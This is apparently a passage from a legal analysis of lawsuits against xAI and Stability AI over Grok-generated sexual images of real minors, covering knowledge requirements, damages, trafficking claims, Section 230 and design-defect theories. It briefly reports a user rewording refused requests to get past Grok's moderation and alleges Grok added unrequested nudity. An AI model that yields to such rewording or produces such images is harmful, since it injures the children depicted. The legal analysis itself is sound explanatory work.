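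The possession claim also depends on knowledge. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a man responsible for images that his web browser had saved automatically, because he did not know about the files and could not control them. xAI controls its servers, so it would have to argue that it did not know the images were there. A statutory defence for people who promptly destroy or report the material is unlikely to help, since it covers only those who had fewer than three images and let no one else see them.

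How long xAI keeps the pictures could also matter. A separate proposed class action, covered in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, accuses the company of reusing such output to train Grok. If so, xAI kept the files for much longer than it takes to send them. Someone may also have chosen them for training, which would be stronger evidence of knowledge than a temporary copy nobody looked at.

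### From a general risk to a particular picture

The plaintiffs' argument about knowledge runs from adults to children. Annika Martin, one of their lawyers, said in the statement Lieff Cabraser published in July that both companies knew a model that could make explicit deepfakes of adults would be "equally capable of producing deepfake CSAM". Set out in full, the argument against xAI is:

1. xAI knew that Grok could make sexual images of real adults.
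2. xAI knew that a model with this ability would also make such images of real children.
3. Grok made sexual images of the plaintiffs as children.
4. Therefore, xAI knowingly made those images.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because xAI advertised sexual content and by August 2025 the press had reported nude deepfakes of a celebrity. The second is plausible, but the lawyers have not yet produced a document showing that anyone at xAI believed it. The third still needs proof, especially for the Tennessee plaintiffs, whose pictures came from an app that may have used another company's model.

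But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument also needs the premise that knowing a machine will make some illegal pictures is enough for the crime, even without knowing that it is making a particular one. Precedent is mostly against that premise.

The main obstacle is *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), about a company that sold videos that an actress had made while under 18. The Supreme Court held that a distributor must know that the material is sexually explicit and that the performer is a minor. It noted that, on a literal reading of the statute, a chemist could be guilty for developing a customer's film that contained CSAM and returning the pictures without looking at them. The Court thought Congress could not have intended that. xAI can compare itself to the chemist, since its machines also process a customer's order without anyone looking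 at the result.

In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the defendant had used false identity papers with numbers that belonged to real people. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the numbers belonged to someone else. By the same reasoning, the plaintiffs may have to show that xAI knew a picture depicted a real minor and not an invented person or an adult.

The plaintiffs' best reply is that xAI designed the image generator, advertised its sexual output and ran it on an enormous scale, which makes it quite different from a chemist who occasionally receives a roll of film containing illegal pictures. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, a person knowingly causes a result if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what they do. If a generator produces enough pictures, it may be practically certain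 that some will be CSAM.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that one in 200 pictures Grok posted on X around New Year 2026 was a sexualised image of a child. At that rate, the chance that a batch of 1,000 pictures contains at least one is 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, but the chance that any given picture is one is only 0.5%. The true rate of CSAM is unknown, but at a different rate, knowing that a batch contains CSAM would still differ from knowing that a particular picture is CSAM.

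Civil law has faced this problem with factories and building sites, whose owners can be almost sure that somebody will eventually get hurt. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which judges often consult, would treat such harm as intentional only if the defendant was substantially certain of harming a particular person or someone in a small, local group. A class of children from across the United States does not fit either description. Courts do not have to apply this limit to § 2252A, but the worry behind it is sensible, because without such a limit they could find that any large business intends its accidents.

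A case against Twitter, now X, gives an example of particular knowledge. A boy told the company that a sexual video of him and a friend at 13 was on its site, and he sent proof of his age. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the video and found no violation. Nobody is known to have sent xAI a comparable warning about the Tennessee plaintiffs before their images were made. The Twitter case is also not a precedent for the plaintiffs winning, because a trial judge dismissed the boys' possession claim on the basis of the company's legal immunity.

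### Wilful blindness

Defendants cannot escape a knowledge requirement by deliberately staying ignorant. The Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court rejected a lower standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Ninth Circuit applies a similar test in criminal cases and confirmed it in *United States v. Heredia* (2007), a drug case.

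Much of what the plaintiffs allege sounds like indifference to a known risk. They say that xAI released a sexual image generator without the safeguards its competitors used. To show wilful blindness, they would need more specific evidence, such as a decision to switch off a filter because it was finding too many children, or an order to staff to stop reviewing a category of pictures. The instruction to "assume good intent", which xAI published for its chatbot in November 2025, gives some support to a claim of wilful blindness, but no evidence so far shows that it applied to the plaintiffs' images.

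Neither xAI nor Stability AI appears to have filed a response to these claims by early December 2026, and there is no reported ruling on them. The best guide to xAI's likely defence is its own lawsuit, filed in July in federal court in Texas, against a Grok user it accuses of making CSAM in breach of its terms of service. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), xAI says Grok refused the user's requests and he kept changing them "in an effort to circumvent Grok's moderation efforts". xAI also says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent NCMEC more than 73,000 reports.

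These figures help xAI answer the charge of wilful blindness, because a company that files tens of thousands of reports is not avoiding the subject altogether. But each report concerns something that xAI's staff or software detected, so the company must often have had information about a particular user. If it then let that user keep making pictures, the later ones would support a much stronger claim than the general argument about adults and children.

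Jane Doe 4's case may be of this kind. CyberScoop reports that xAI sent NCMEC a tip in February 2026 that included only the original photograph of her. That photograph was innocent, so something else must have prompted the report, perhaps her stepfather's requests or the results. Nobody has published the dates of his roughly 7,000 files, which would show whether he made any of them after xAI flagged him.

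xAI could still argue that an alert from software is not knowledge. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a case about searches without a warrant, the Ninth Circuit stressed that no Google employee had looked at the files Google's software had flagged. But Google had reported the files to NCMEC. If a company builds an alarm and then ignores it, a jury could well decide that it was avoiding the truth deliberately.

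The case against Stability AI is weaker on all three counts because the company did not run the model that made the pictures. In a passage CyberScoop quotes, the plaintiffs' lawyers write that Stability AI knew its models "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM". Foreseeability is a negligence concept, and foreseeing such use falls well short of knowing about a particular picture. The allegation that Stability AI trained early models on CSAM could support a possession claim if the company knew the images were there. But that claim would belong to the children in the training data, and the plaintiffs do not appear to be among them.

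### A victim "while a minor"

Masha's Law could exclude Doe 4 because it gives the right to sue only to someone who was a victim "while a minor". The definition of CSAM covers her, since she was about 11 in the photograph. But she was in her 20s by July 2026, so she was at least 18 when Grok gained photo editing in March 2025. If her stepfather made all the images with Grok, she was an adult when each crime took place.

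Doe 4's lawyers can point out that the statute covers injuries suffered in adulthood, but that wording refers to the injury, not the crime. They could also cite *Elden v. Nirvana* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit let a man sue over recent reissues of an album cover that showed him naked as a baby, because each republication could cause a new injury. However, the band first published that photograph when he was a baby, whereas no one is known to have used Doe 4's photograph illegally while she was a child.

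She has a fallback in § 2252A(f), which the March complaint also cites. According to Justia's summary of *Doe v. Boland* (2012), this provision gives a civil remedy to "any person aggrieved" by child pornography. The person need not have been a minor, and the remedy can include compensation and punitive damages. But it does not include the flat $150,000, so she would have to prove her loss.

### What $150,000 could become

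Masha's Law lets victims claim a flat $150,000 in damages. This is useful because the harm is real but hard to measure in money, and because a flat sum spares victims a detailed inquiry into their suffering.

*Doe v. Boland*, the case about an expert witness's courtroom exhibits, is the closest precedent for awarding damages over morphed images. The trial judge awarded $150,000 to each of the two girls, according to the appeal opinion in *Jane Doe, et al v. Dean Boland*. Boland argued that the girls had suffered no personal injury because they did not know about the pictures. The Sixth Circuit rejected this, comparing the harm to defamation, which can damage a person's reputation without their knowledge. It also held that the girls did not have to prove an amount of loss. The plaintiffs suing xAI describe nightmares, insomnia and depression, so they should have less trouble showing personal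 injury than the girls in *Boland* did.

The case is much less help on knowledge. Boland chose each photograph and altered it himself, so he knew exactly what he had made.

It also leaves open how to count when there are many files. The plaintiffs' lawyers use both "per victim" and "per violation", and on counts II and III they demand the sum from "each Defendant", which in March meant both X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC. The complaint first describes Doe 1's files as four nude images and a video, but it counts only three images and the video when applying the legal definition. The table uses the lower total of four files and assumes the same number for each of 1,000 class members.

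| How a court might count | Doe 1 | Class of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Once per victim | $150,000 | $150 million |
| Once for each of the three counts | $450,000 | $450 million |
| Once for each file | $600,000 | $600 million |
| Each file under each count | $1.8 million | $1.8 billion |
| The same, with counts II and III doubled for two defendants | $3 million | $3 billion |

The text of the statute favours the lowest figure. It does not contain the words "per victim" or "per violation". It offers a choice between the person's actual damages and a fixed $150,000. Actual damages are a single total for everything the person suffered, so the fixed amount is most naturally read as a single sum too. It would also be odd to award three payments for the one short act of generating a picture and sending it back, even if that act breaks three rules.

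The lawyers could argue that, with a single payment, a defendant would owe no more for a thousand pictures than for one. That is a real weakness of the single payment if Doe 4's stepfather made about 7,000 files, but a victim of conduct on that scale can seek her actual losses and punitive damages instead.

Even if the judge accepted a higher count, the total damages might be unconstitutional. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury's findings about unlawful automated calls led to damages of $925 million, at $500 a call. The Ninth Circuit held that a total can be large enough to violate due process even when Congress set the amount for each violation, and it sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this total did. A company facing billions of dollars in damages over pictures no employee had seen would raise this argument.

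### Was there a commercial sex act?

Count IV relies on two trafficking statutes. The first, 18 U.S.C. § 1591, makes it a crime to recruit, entice or obtain a minor, among other acts, while knowing or recklessly disregarding that the minor "will be caused to engage in a commercial sex act". It also makes it a crime to profit knowingly from taking part in a venture that does this. The second, § 1595, lets victims sue both the traffickers and those who profit.

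The lawyers allege that the commercial sex acts were the "production, possession, and distribution" of the plaintiffs' CSAM. This is the weakest part of the federal claims. The statute defines a commercial sex act as "any sex act" for which someone gives or receives anything of value, and the lawyers don't say that any plaintiff engaged in one. The original photographs show the girls at a school dance, on a beach or asleep on a couch.

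Congress wrote the CSAM definition to cover fake images, including a picture modified so that a minor "appears" to engage in sexual conduct. Because Congress put no such wording in the trafficking statute, a judge is unlikely to add it.

Courts have applied the trafficking law to recordings of real sex acts. In *Doe v. Mindgeek USA* (2021), a federal judge in California let a woman pursue a trafficking claim against the owner of Pornhub over videos that a former boyfriend had filmed when she was 16. Those videos recorded a real sex act and had commercial value. An AI-altered photograph also has commercial value, but it does not record a real sex act.

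The March complaint seems meant to get around this by alleging that the friend used Doe 1's trust to "entice" her to send him photographs, since "entices" is one of the verbs in § 1591. But sending an ordinary photograph is not a sex act, and the argument would not help Doe 2, whose picture apparently came from Instagram.

### Barter and the meaning of a venture

The commercial element is less of a problem. Doe 1's friend allegedly traded her files for sexual images of other minors, and "anything of value" need not be money. In *United States v. Cook* (2015), the Eighth Circuit held that sexual photographs and videos could qualify. But the thing of value must be given on account of the sex act, and traders gave the friend images in return for a file, not for anything Doe 1 had done. Some of the children in the images he received may have been trafficking victims and have a better claim than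 Doe 1, but they are not plaintiffs.

The lawyers also have to show that xAI benefited and took part in a venture. They cite subscriptions and licence fees as the benefit. In January 2026 xAI limited its image tools to paying subscribers. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026) quotes the lawyers as saying that this "merely ensures that xAI will profit from all such content". The restriction may help plaintiffs whose images were made later, but for the Tennessee plaintiffs, the lawyers need evidence that the friend's app paid xAI in 2025.

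Participation is harder to prove, and appeals courts differ on how much a defendant must know. *G.G. v. Salesforce.com* (2023) is the most helpful decision for the plaintiffs. Salesforce had sold customised software and support to Backpage, a website notorious for sex advertisements. The Seventh Circuit let a girl's trafficking claim proceed although Salesforce had allegedly never heard of her. At that stage, it was enough that Salesforce should have known what Backpage's business was. If xAI gave similar help to an app that openly sold fake nudes of minors, the plaintiffs could use this reasoning to address the lack of particular knowledge that weakens counts I to III. So far, they have not named the app.

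The Ninth Circuit is stricter, at least when a trafficking claim has to overcome the immunity of online services. In *Does 1–6 v. Reddit* (2022), it held that earning advertising money from forums where users posted CSAM did not in itself make Reddit a participant in trafficking. A company must knowingly assist, support or facilitate the crime, and turning a blind eye is not enough. The March complaint alleges that xAI had "actual knowledge" of a venture to draw Does 1 to 3 into commercial sex acts, but offers no facts suggesting that anyone at the company had heard of them.

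Count IV could also slow the case. Section 1595 requires a court to pause a civil trafficking suit while a criminal case over the same events is pending, and another federal law has a similar rule for suits over injuries to children. KQED reports that xAI has already sought a pause in the other Grok class action in San Jose, citing related criminal proceedings. Judge Pitts later declined to pause that case, according to Law360. In the Tennessee plaintiffs' case, xAI could cite the friend's arrest and the charges against the man accused of altering Doe 5's photograph.

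## Whether Section 230 shields a company whose model makes the image

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If it also protected xAI from claims over Grok's images, the company could defeat most of the thirteen counts without disputing what it knew. The day after the teenagers sued, Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that their case might test how far the law reaches.

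xAI does not appear to have raised this defence against the Tennessee plaintiffs by early December 2026. It would probably lose on pictures that its own model made, but no appeals court has decided the question.

### What the statute covers

The central sentence is only 26 words long. As Reason quotes it, no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit turned this into a three-part test. A company is immune if:

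1. it provides an interactive computer service, such as a website or app that many people reach through a server;
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information; and
3. somebody else provided that information.

Grok easily meets the first part. The main dispute is over the third, because the user supplies a photograph and a request, but the model makes the new picture. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, asks, "When an AI model generates an output, whose speech is it?"

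The statute's definition of a content provider favours the plaintiffs. It includes anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information, so the user and the company can both be providers of the same image. If xAI counts as a provider, it would have no immunity for the image, even if the user deserved most of the blame.

xAI's knowledge matters much less under Section 230 than under Masha's Law. A website generally keeps its immunity even if it ignores a complaint about a user's post, so proof that xAI's managers had heard warnings about Grok would not defeat the defence.

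### Who made the picture illegal?

In three paragraphs of the March *Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs seem to answer a Section 230 defence in advance. They allege that the user "does not direct or control any individual step" of generation after making the request (paragraph 18), and that the picture did not exist before the model made it and could not have existed without it (paragraph 19). They also allege that the photographs became unlawful only on xAI's servers (paragraph 119), an allegation that is also important to the production claim.

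The point about individual steps is the weakest of these. Someone who uses an app to turn a photograph black and white doesn't control the calculations either, but most people would say that person edited the photograph. Paragraph 119 is more useful because the Ninth Circuit looks at who contributed to the illegality.

xAI's likely answer is that Grok is a neutral tool that follows its users' instructions. Musk's January 2026 warning to users who made illegal content rests on a similar idea. So does the company's July lawsuit against a Grok user in Texas. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI wants the user to pay for lawsuits that his victims bring against the company, under an indemnification clause in its terms of service. The filing refers to "bad actors who abuse its tool", and notes that the terms prohibit "nudifying real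 persons".

On this view, the same software will put a hat on a dog or undress a schoolgirl, and the user chooses which. Several Ninth Circuit decisions give the argument some support:

- In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), someone created a false dating profile of an actress by answering a website's questionnaire. The court held the site immune because the user had chosen the answers.
- In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the court treated a business's star rating as users' information, although Yelp's software had calculated it from their reviews.
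- In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a man died after buying drugs from someone he had met through an online forum. The court treated the site's recommendations and notifications as neutral tools.

*Kimzey* may be xAI's best precedent, because Yelp's software combined users' reviews into an average rating that no single user had written. But that average added no new accusation to the reviews, whereas a nudified photograph shows a body that was not in the user's photograph.

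The leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), concerned a website for people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them using the answers. The Ninth Circuit held that a company becomes a content provider if it contributes materially to what is allegedly illegal about the content. Roommates.com did so by requiring answers to its questions, but it remained immune for whatever users wrote in an open comments box.

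The opinion also includes an example that closely fits the Tennessee pictures. A website that corrects a user's spelling keeps its immunity, but it loses that immunity if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art, because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel. The plaintiffs say that xAI's model made a similar change when it turned innocent photographs into sexual images.

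xAI could reply that the website in this example acts on its own initiative, while Grok does what the user asks. This is a real difference, but probably not enough. A morphed image is illegal because it combines a recognisable minor with sexually explicit conduct. The user's photograph supplies the minor and the model supplies the explicit picture. Even if the user asked for exactly that, xAI seems to be responsible at least "in part".

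The company's position would be even weaker if the model added unrequested nudity. The *Class Action Complaint* in the other San Jose case alleges that Grok's spicy mode almost always showed women topless, even when the user had not asked for nudity. It also quotes published instructions that gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless another instruction imposed one. These allegations undermine the claim that Grok was neutral about sex, but they contain little about children. Nobody has published what Jane Doe 1's friend typed.

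### What courts have said about generative AI

The most relevant ruling so far came in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about penny stocks. Investors said that Facebook's advertising software had written text and generated images for fraudulent advertisements. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, who sits in the same federal district as the Tennessee case, refused to dismiss their suit under Section 230. He accepted that the software would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

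The reasoning about the scammer applies easily to a Grok user. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one reading under which the statute would not cover new material a model produces, as opposed to material it repeats word for word.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The scammers alone had decided what those advertisements would say. The difference between the two cases resembles the difference between a social network that shows a user's fake nude to more people and a company whose model makes the fake.

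Judge P. Casey Pitts, who is hearing the other Grok class action in San Jose, faced a related question in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024). An Australian businessman sued over scam ads that used his likeness, and Pitts declined to dismiss the case because the parties disputed how much Meta's software had contributed to the ads. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) points out that neither *Forrest* nor *Bouck* set a fixed rule.

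| Case | What the company's software allegedly did | Result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Helped assemble and improve scam advertisements | No dismissal, because the facts were in dispute |
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024) | Moderated content with AI | Immunity applied |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Wrote text and generated images for scam advertisements | No dismissal on this ground |
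| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Spread scam advertisements | Immunity applied |
| *St. Clair v. xAI* | Generated and spread sexual pictures of an adult woman | No reported ruling |
| The other San Jose case against xAI | Altered photographs and, for three of the four plaintiffs, posted the results on X | No reported ruling |

*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, July 2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to grant immunity early when plaintiffs say that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content. That is fair, but the description rests mainly on *Forrest* and *Bouck*, and the plaintiffs should not rely too heavily on either. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that Seeborg was ruling on a motion to dismiss and made no findings of fact. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other judges. And Seeborg dismissed *Bouck*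 on 11 June because federal securities law barred the state-law claims, so the Ninth Circuit may never review the Section 230 ruling.

The writer Ashley St. Clair, represented by the law firm C.A. Goldberg, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, and the case soon moved to federal court. The latest reported dispute is over whether it belongs in Texas. *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge refused in July to delay its transfer there. The reported rulings in the other San Jose case are also procedural.

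Some AI companies have avoided using Section 230 as a defence. When a mother sued Character Technologies over its chatbot's alleged role in her son's suicide, the company's motion to dismiss relied on the First Amendment instead. The company may have doubted that a Section 230 defence would succeed, or wanted to avoid setting a bad precedent.

Lawyers who write about the subject mostly expect the defence to fail. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, an article published by a Harvard law journal, predicted that courts would deny immunity to AI systems that materially contribute to content. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark that AI now generates material that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Those verbs come from the statute's list of what protected software may do. xAI could point out that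 the list also includes reorganising and translating content, though neither word naturally describes inventing a naked body. Gorsuch was speaking during oral argument in a case about YouTube recommendations, so his remark has no legal force.

### The risk of winning this argument

Goldman describes a pattern in which plaintiffs get past Section 230 with an argument that later ruins their case. In *Bouck*, for example, the investors said that Meta had helped create the false statements. That argument defeated Meta's immunity but turned the suit into a securities case that they could not bring under state law.

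The Tennessee plaintiffs are in a better position, because their answer to Section 230 and their production claim both depend on xAI having made the pictures. But their account makes it somewhat harder to show that xAI committed a crime knowingly, as Masha's Law requires. If the model performs every step by itself, no xAI employee directs those steps either.

They could cite *Bouck* in reply. In that case, Meta said software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then say it had no idea what was going on. Goldman criticises Seeborg for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine can be said to know something. The criticism is fair, and a judge applying a criminal statute would need to be more careful.

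### Public posts, private answers and other companies' apps

The immunity argument changes with the way a picture reaches people, as does the number of companies involved.

| Situation | Who supplies what | How strong is a Section 230 defence for xAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok posts an altered picture on X | A user supplies the photograph and request; xAI's model makes the picture; Grok's account publishes it | Very weak |
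| Grok returns a picture privately in its app | The user supplies the photograph and request; xAI's model makes the picture and sends it back | Weak |
| Another company's app uses xAI's model | The user and perhaps the app supply the request; xAI's model makes the picture; the app delivers it | Somewhat stronger, but still weak if xAI's model made the picture |

The other San Jose case is mostly about public posts. xAI's model makes the picture and Grok's own account publishes it, so it is hard to see who else could be the speaker. X has a much better defence for hosting a user's later repost of the same picture. Goldman reports in *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* that a Texas court held in *Taddeo-Waite v. X* that Section 230 "clearly bars" claims over another user's graphic post. Villanueva (2026), writing for Lawfare, discusses a related mix of roles, in which X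 spreads fake videos while Grok tells users whether they are real.

Grok seems to have sent the pictures of Jane Does 4 and 5 privately to the user, since there is no sign that it posted them publicly. Similarly, KQED reports that the father of one of the four plaintiffs in the other San Jose case allegedly used Grok to alter childhood photographs of her, and that the pictures did not appear on X.

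Section 230 applies only to claims that treat a company as a publisher or speaker, so xAI would hurt its defence under that law if it argued that it published nothing when Grok answers privately. A claim that xAI made or kept an illegal file is less obviously about publishing than a claim that it distributed one.

For Does 1 to 3, xAI could present itself as a behind-the-scenes supplier. The app's owner chose the customers, designed the buttons and may have written hidden instructions to produce nudity. These choices make the app a content provider too, but they don't stop xAI from being one. In a similar case against LiveRamp, a data broker that compiled files on people for sale, the court treated the company as a provider of those files even though it was not the only source of their contents, according to Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*.

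If the app ran on one of Stability AI's open-weight models, Section 230 also fits poorly, because releasing an unsafe model is not the same as publishing a user's information. A company whose model runs on someone else's computer also may not be providing an online service.

### Design claims

The plaintiffs can also argue that Section 230 does not bar their design claims, whoever made the pictures, because those claims concern a dangerous product rather than the publication of anything.

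The Ninth Circuit accepted such an argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car crash after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The parents of two of them said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court let their claim proceed because a company can owe a duty to design a reasonably safe product whether or not it publishes anything. Snap also failed the third part of the immunity test because it had created the filter itself.

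A claim can still fall under Section 230 when it is framed as product liability, as in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). A 15-year-old boy had joined the dating app by claiming to be an adult, and four men he met there sexually assaulted him. He argued that the app was defective because it matched children with adults. The Ninth Circuit held Grindr immune because preventing such matches would have required the company to monitor and block information from its users.

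Later in 2025, in *Doe 1 v. X Corp.*, the same court let two boys proceed with claims that Twitter had made CSAM too hard to report and had failed to alert NCMEC promptly. It rejected their claims about features that helped the material spread. Google and TikTok soon argued that the decision did not exempt every claim about reporting tools from Section 230, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025).

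xAI could use *Grindr* against the proposal that it should have screened users' requests and photographs, because both come from users. The comparison is poor, though. Grindr would have been policing what its users told one another, whereas xAI would be deciding whether to carry out an order for a picture. *Grindr* is even less relevant to filtering the training data or checking finished pictures, since these safeguards concern xAI's own model and its output. The design claims therefore have a good chance of surviving Section 230 even if a judge decided that the user alone had provided the pictures.

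### Exceptions for crimes, trafficking and intellectual property

Section 230 does not limit the enforcement of federal criminal law, and it specifically mentions the chapter on the sexual exploitation of children. Masha's Law is part of that chapter, so the plaintiffs could argue that their claims are exempt. Courts have generally rejected this argument. In *Doe v. Bates* (2006), a federal judge in Texas held that the exception did not cover a civil suit against Yahoo over CSAM in one of its online groups. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), the Ninth Circuit also limited the exception to criminal prosecutions, though the Supreme Court later vacated that judgment without deciding how Section 230 applied.

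Prosecutors could charge xAI with distributing child sexual abuse material without facing a Section 230 defense, but victims suing over the same crime would have to overcome one.

The plaintiffs may also be able to argue that CSAM is contraband and not the kind of "information" that Congress meant to protect, as the judge reasoned in *Doe v. Mindgeek*, the Pornhub case. But another federal judge in California applied Section 230 to the possession claim against Twitter, so the plaintiffs cannot rely on this argument.

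In 2018, Congress created a separate exception for trafficking, under which Section 230 does not bar a civil trafficking claim "if the conduct underlying the claim constitutes a violation of" the criminal trafficking statute. In *Does 1–6 v. Reddit*, the Ninth Circuit held that the exception applies only if the website itself, and not just its users, violated that statute. Victims relying on the exception must therefore show that the website knowingly assisted trafficking, whereas they can normally sue a business that merely should have known about it. The exception is unlikely to help the Tennessee plaintiffs much because their trafficking claim is weak.

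Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, but in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited it to federal intellectual property. Under that ruling, the exception does not save count V, which accuses xAI of using the plaintiffs' likenesses for profit, because the right to control one's likeness comes from California law. The Third Circuit rejected that limit in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), but its decisions do not bind the court in San Jose.

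### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle the question with a bill stating that AI companies would not be immune for content their systems generate. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune that Hawley proposed the bill because he expected courts to extend Section 230 as far as possible. Since then, courts have mostly declined to extend it to content that a company's AI helped create.

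The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Another later bill, the Sunset Section 230 Act from Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham, would repeal the whole statute two years after becoming law. Neither appears to have passed by early December 2026, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The two-year delay makes the Sunset Act especially unlikely to help the Tennessee plaintiffs, whose pictures date from 2025.

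## Whether Grok was defectively designed

Counts VII and VIII accuse xAI of selling a defectively designed product. Count VII is a strict-liability claim, so xAI could be liable even if it was careful. Count VIII is a negligence claim, so the plaintiffs would have to show that a reasonable company would have built something safer. Neither count requires proof that anyone at xAI knew about the plaintiffs' pictures, which is the hardest thing to prove in the federal claims. But the plaintiffs must convince a judge that an AI model can be a product, and convince a jury that xAI could have made a safer one.

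### Is an AI model a product?

California's courts developed strict product liability for factory goods. SCOCAblog's essay *The platform is the product* traces the idea to a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, in which Justice Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective goods because they can foresee hazards and insure against them. The doctrine does not cover services. The American Law Institute's Restatement defines a product as tangible property but can include software that people buy and use in a similar way.

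Judges have disagreed about whether apps qualify.

| Case | Software | Ruling on whether it is a product |
|---|---|---|
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (California state court) | Social media apps | No, they are services |
| *Neville v. Snap* (California state court) | Snapchat | Too early to decide |
| Federal social media litigation (Northern District of California) | Five companies' platforms | Some individual features can be |
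| *Bogard v. TikTok* (federal court, San Jose) | Systems for moderating videos | No |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court, Florida) | A chatbot app | Yes, for claims about its design |

*Garcia* is the closest case to the Tennessee lawsuit. A mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbot, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the defective design claim go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, count the decision among the first rulings on that question.

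That distinction is a problem for the Tennessee plaintiffs, because their injuries came from Grok's output. But the chatbot's messages also allegedly harmed the boy in *Garcia*, and Conway reasoned that design flaws, such as the lack of age checks, had made those conversations possible. A missing filter in an image generator is a similar flaw.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says *Garcia* confirms that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to AI systems. One trial judge's ruling is limited evidence for that conclusion. The case settled before an appeals court could review it, according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*.

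Other plaintiffs have since brought similar claims, including a consolidated action against OpenAI that the National Law Review describes as part of a growing wave. Few of these cases have produced a decision on whether the product was defective. In one, about a man who killed his mother and himself after talking to ChatGPT, OpenAI asked for the federal suit to be dismissed or paused because of a related state case. It was refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but that dispute was about procedure.

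xAI will probably argue what Google argued in San Jose in May 2026, in a father's suit over his son's suicide. Google said that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026). SCOCAblog anticipates this argument in its discussion of social media. A feed shows each user something different, but every user gets the same software, just as a hammer is a product whatever its owner builds. The comparison works quite well for Grok, since xAI decides once, for everybody, which filters to install.

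*Bogard* could be more troublesome for the plaintiffs because it comes from the same courthouse. In February 2025, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed parents' product claims against YouTube and TikTok. She found that the parents had not clearly identified the product or the defect, and that content moderation was not subject to product liability law, according to the law firm Dechert. She later dismissed their amended complaint too, in the *Order Granting Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. xAI could describe its filters as content moderation. The plaintiffs could answer that YouTube and TikTok were moderating other people's videos, whereas xAI's filters control what its own model makes.

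They should also name each missing feature separately. In the federal litigation that combines hundreds of social media cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California examined the platforms feature by feature in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*. She did not rule on whether a whole platform was a product.

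Count VIII may survive even if count VII fails. The judge in *K.G.M.* threw out the product claims but allowed a negligence claim, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. A Los Angeles judge has since refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

Jane Does 1 to 3 face a further difficulty because the March *Class Action Complaint* describes the product as the Grok app that people download from Apple's and Google's stores, but the friend allegedly used another company's app. These three plaintiffs would have to argue that xAI's model was a defective component of that app. xAI could reply that whoever built the app had made it dangerous.

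### California's two tests for a defect

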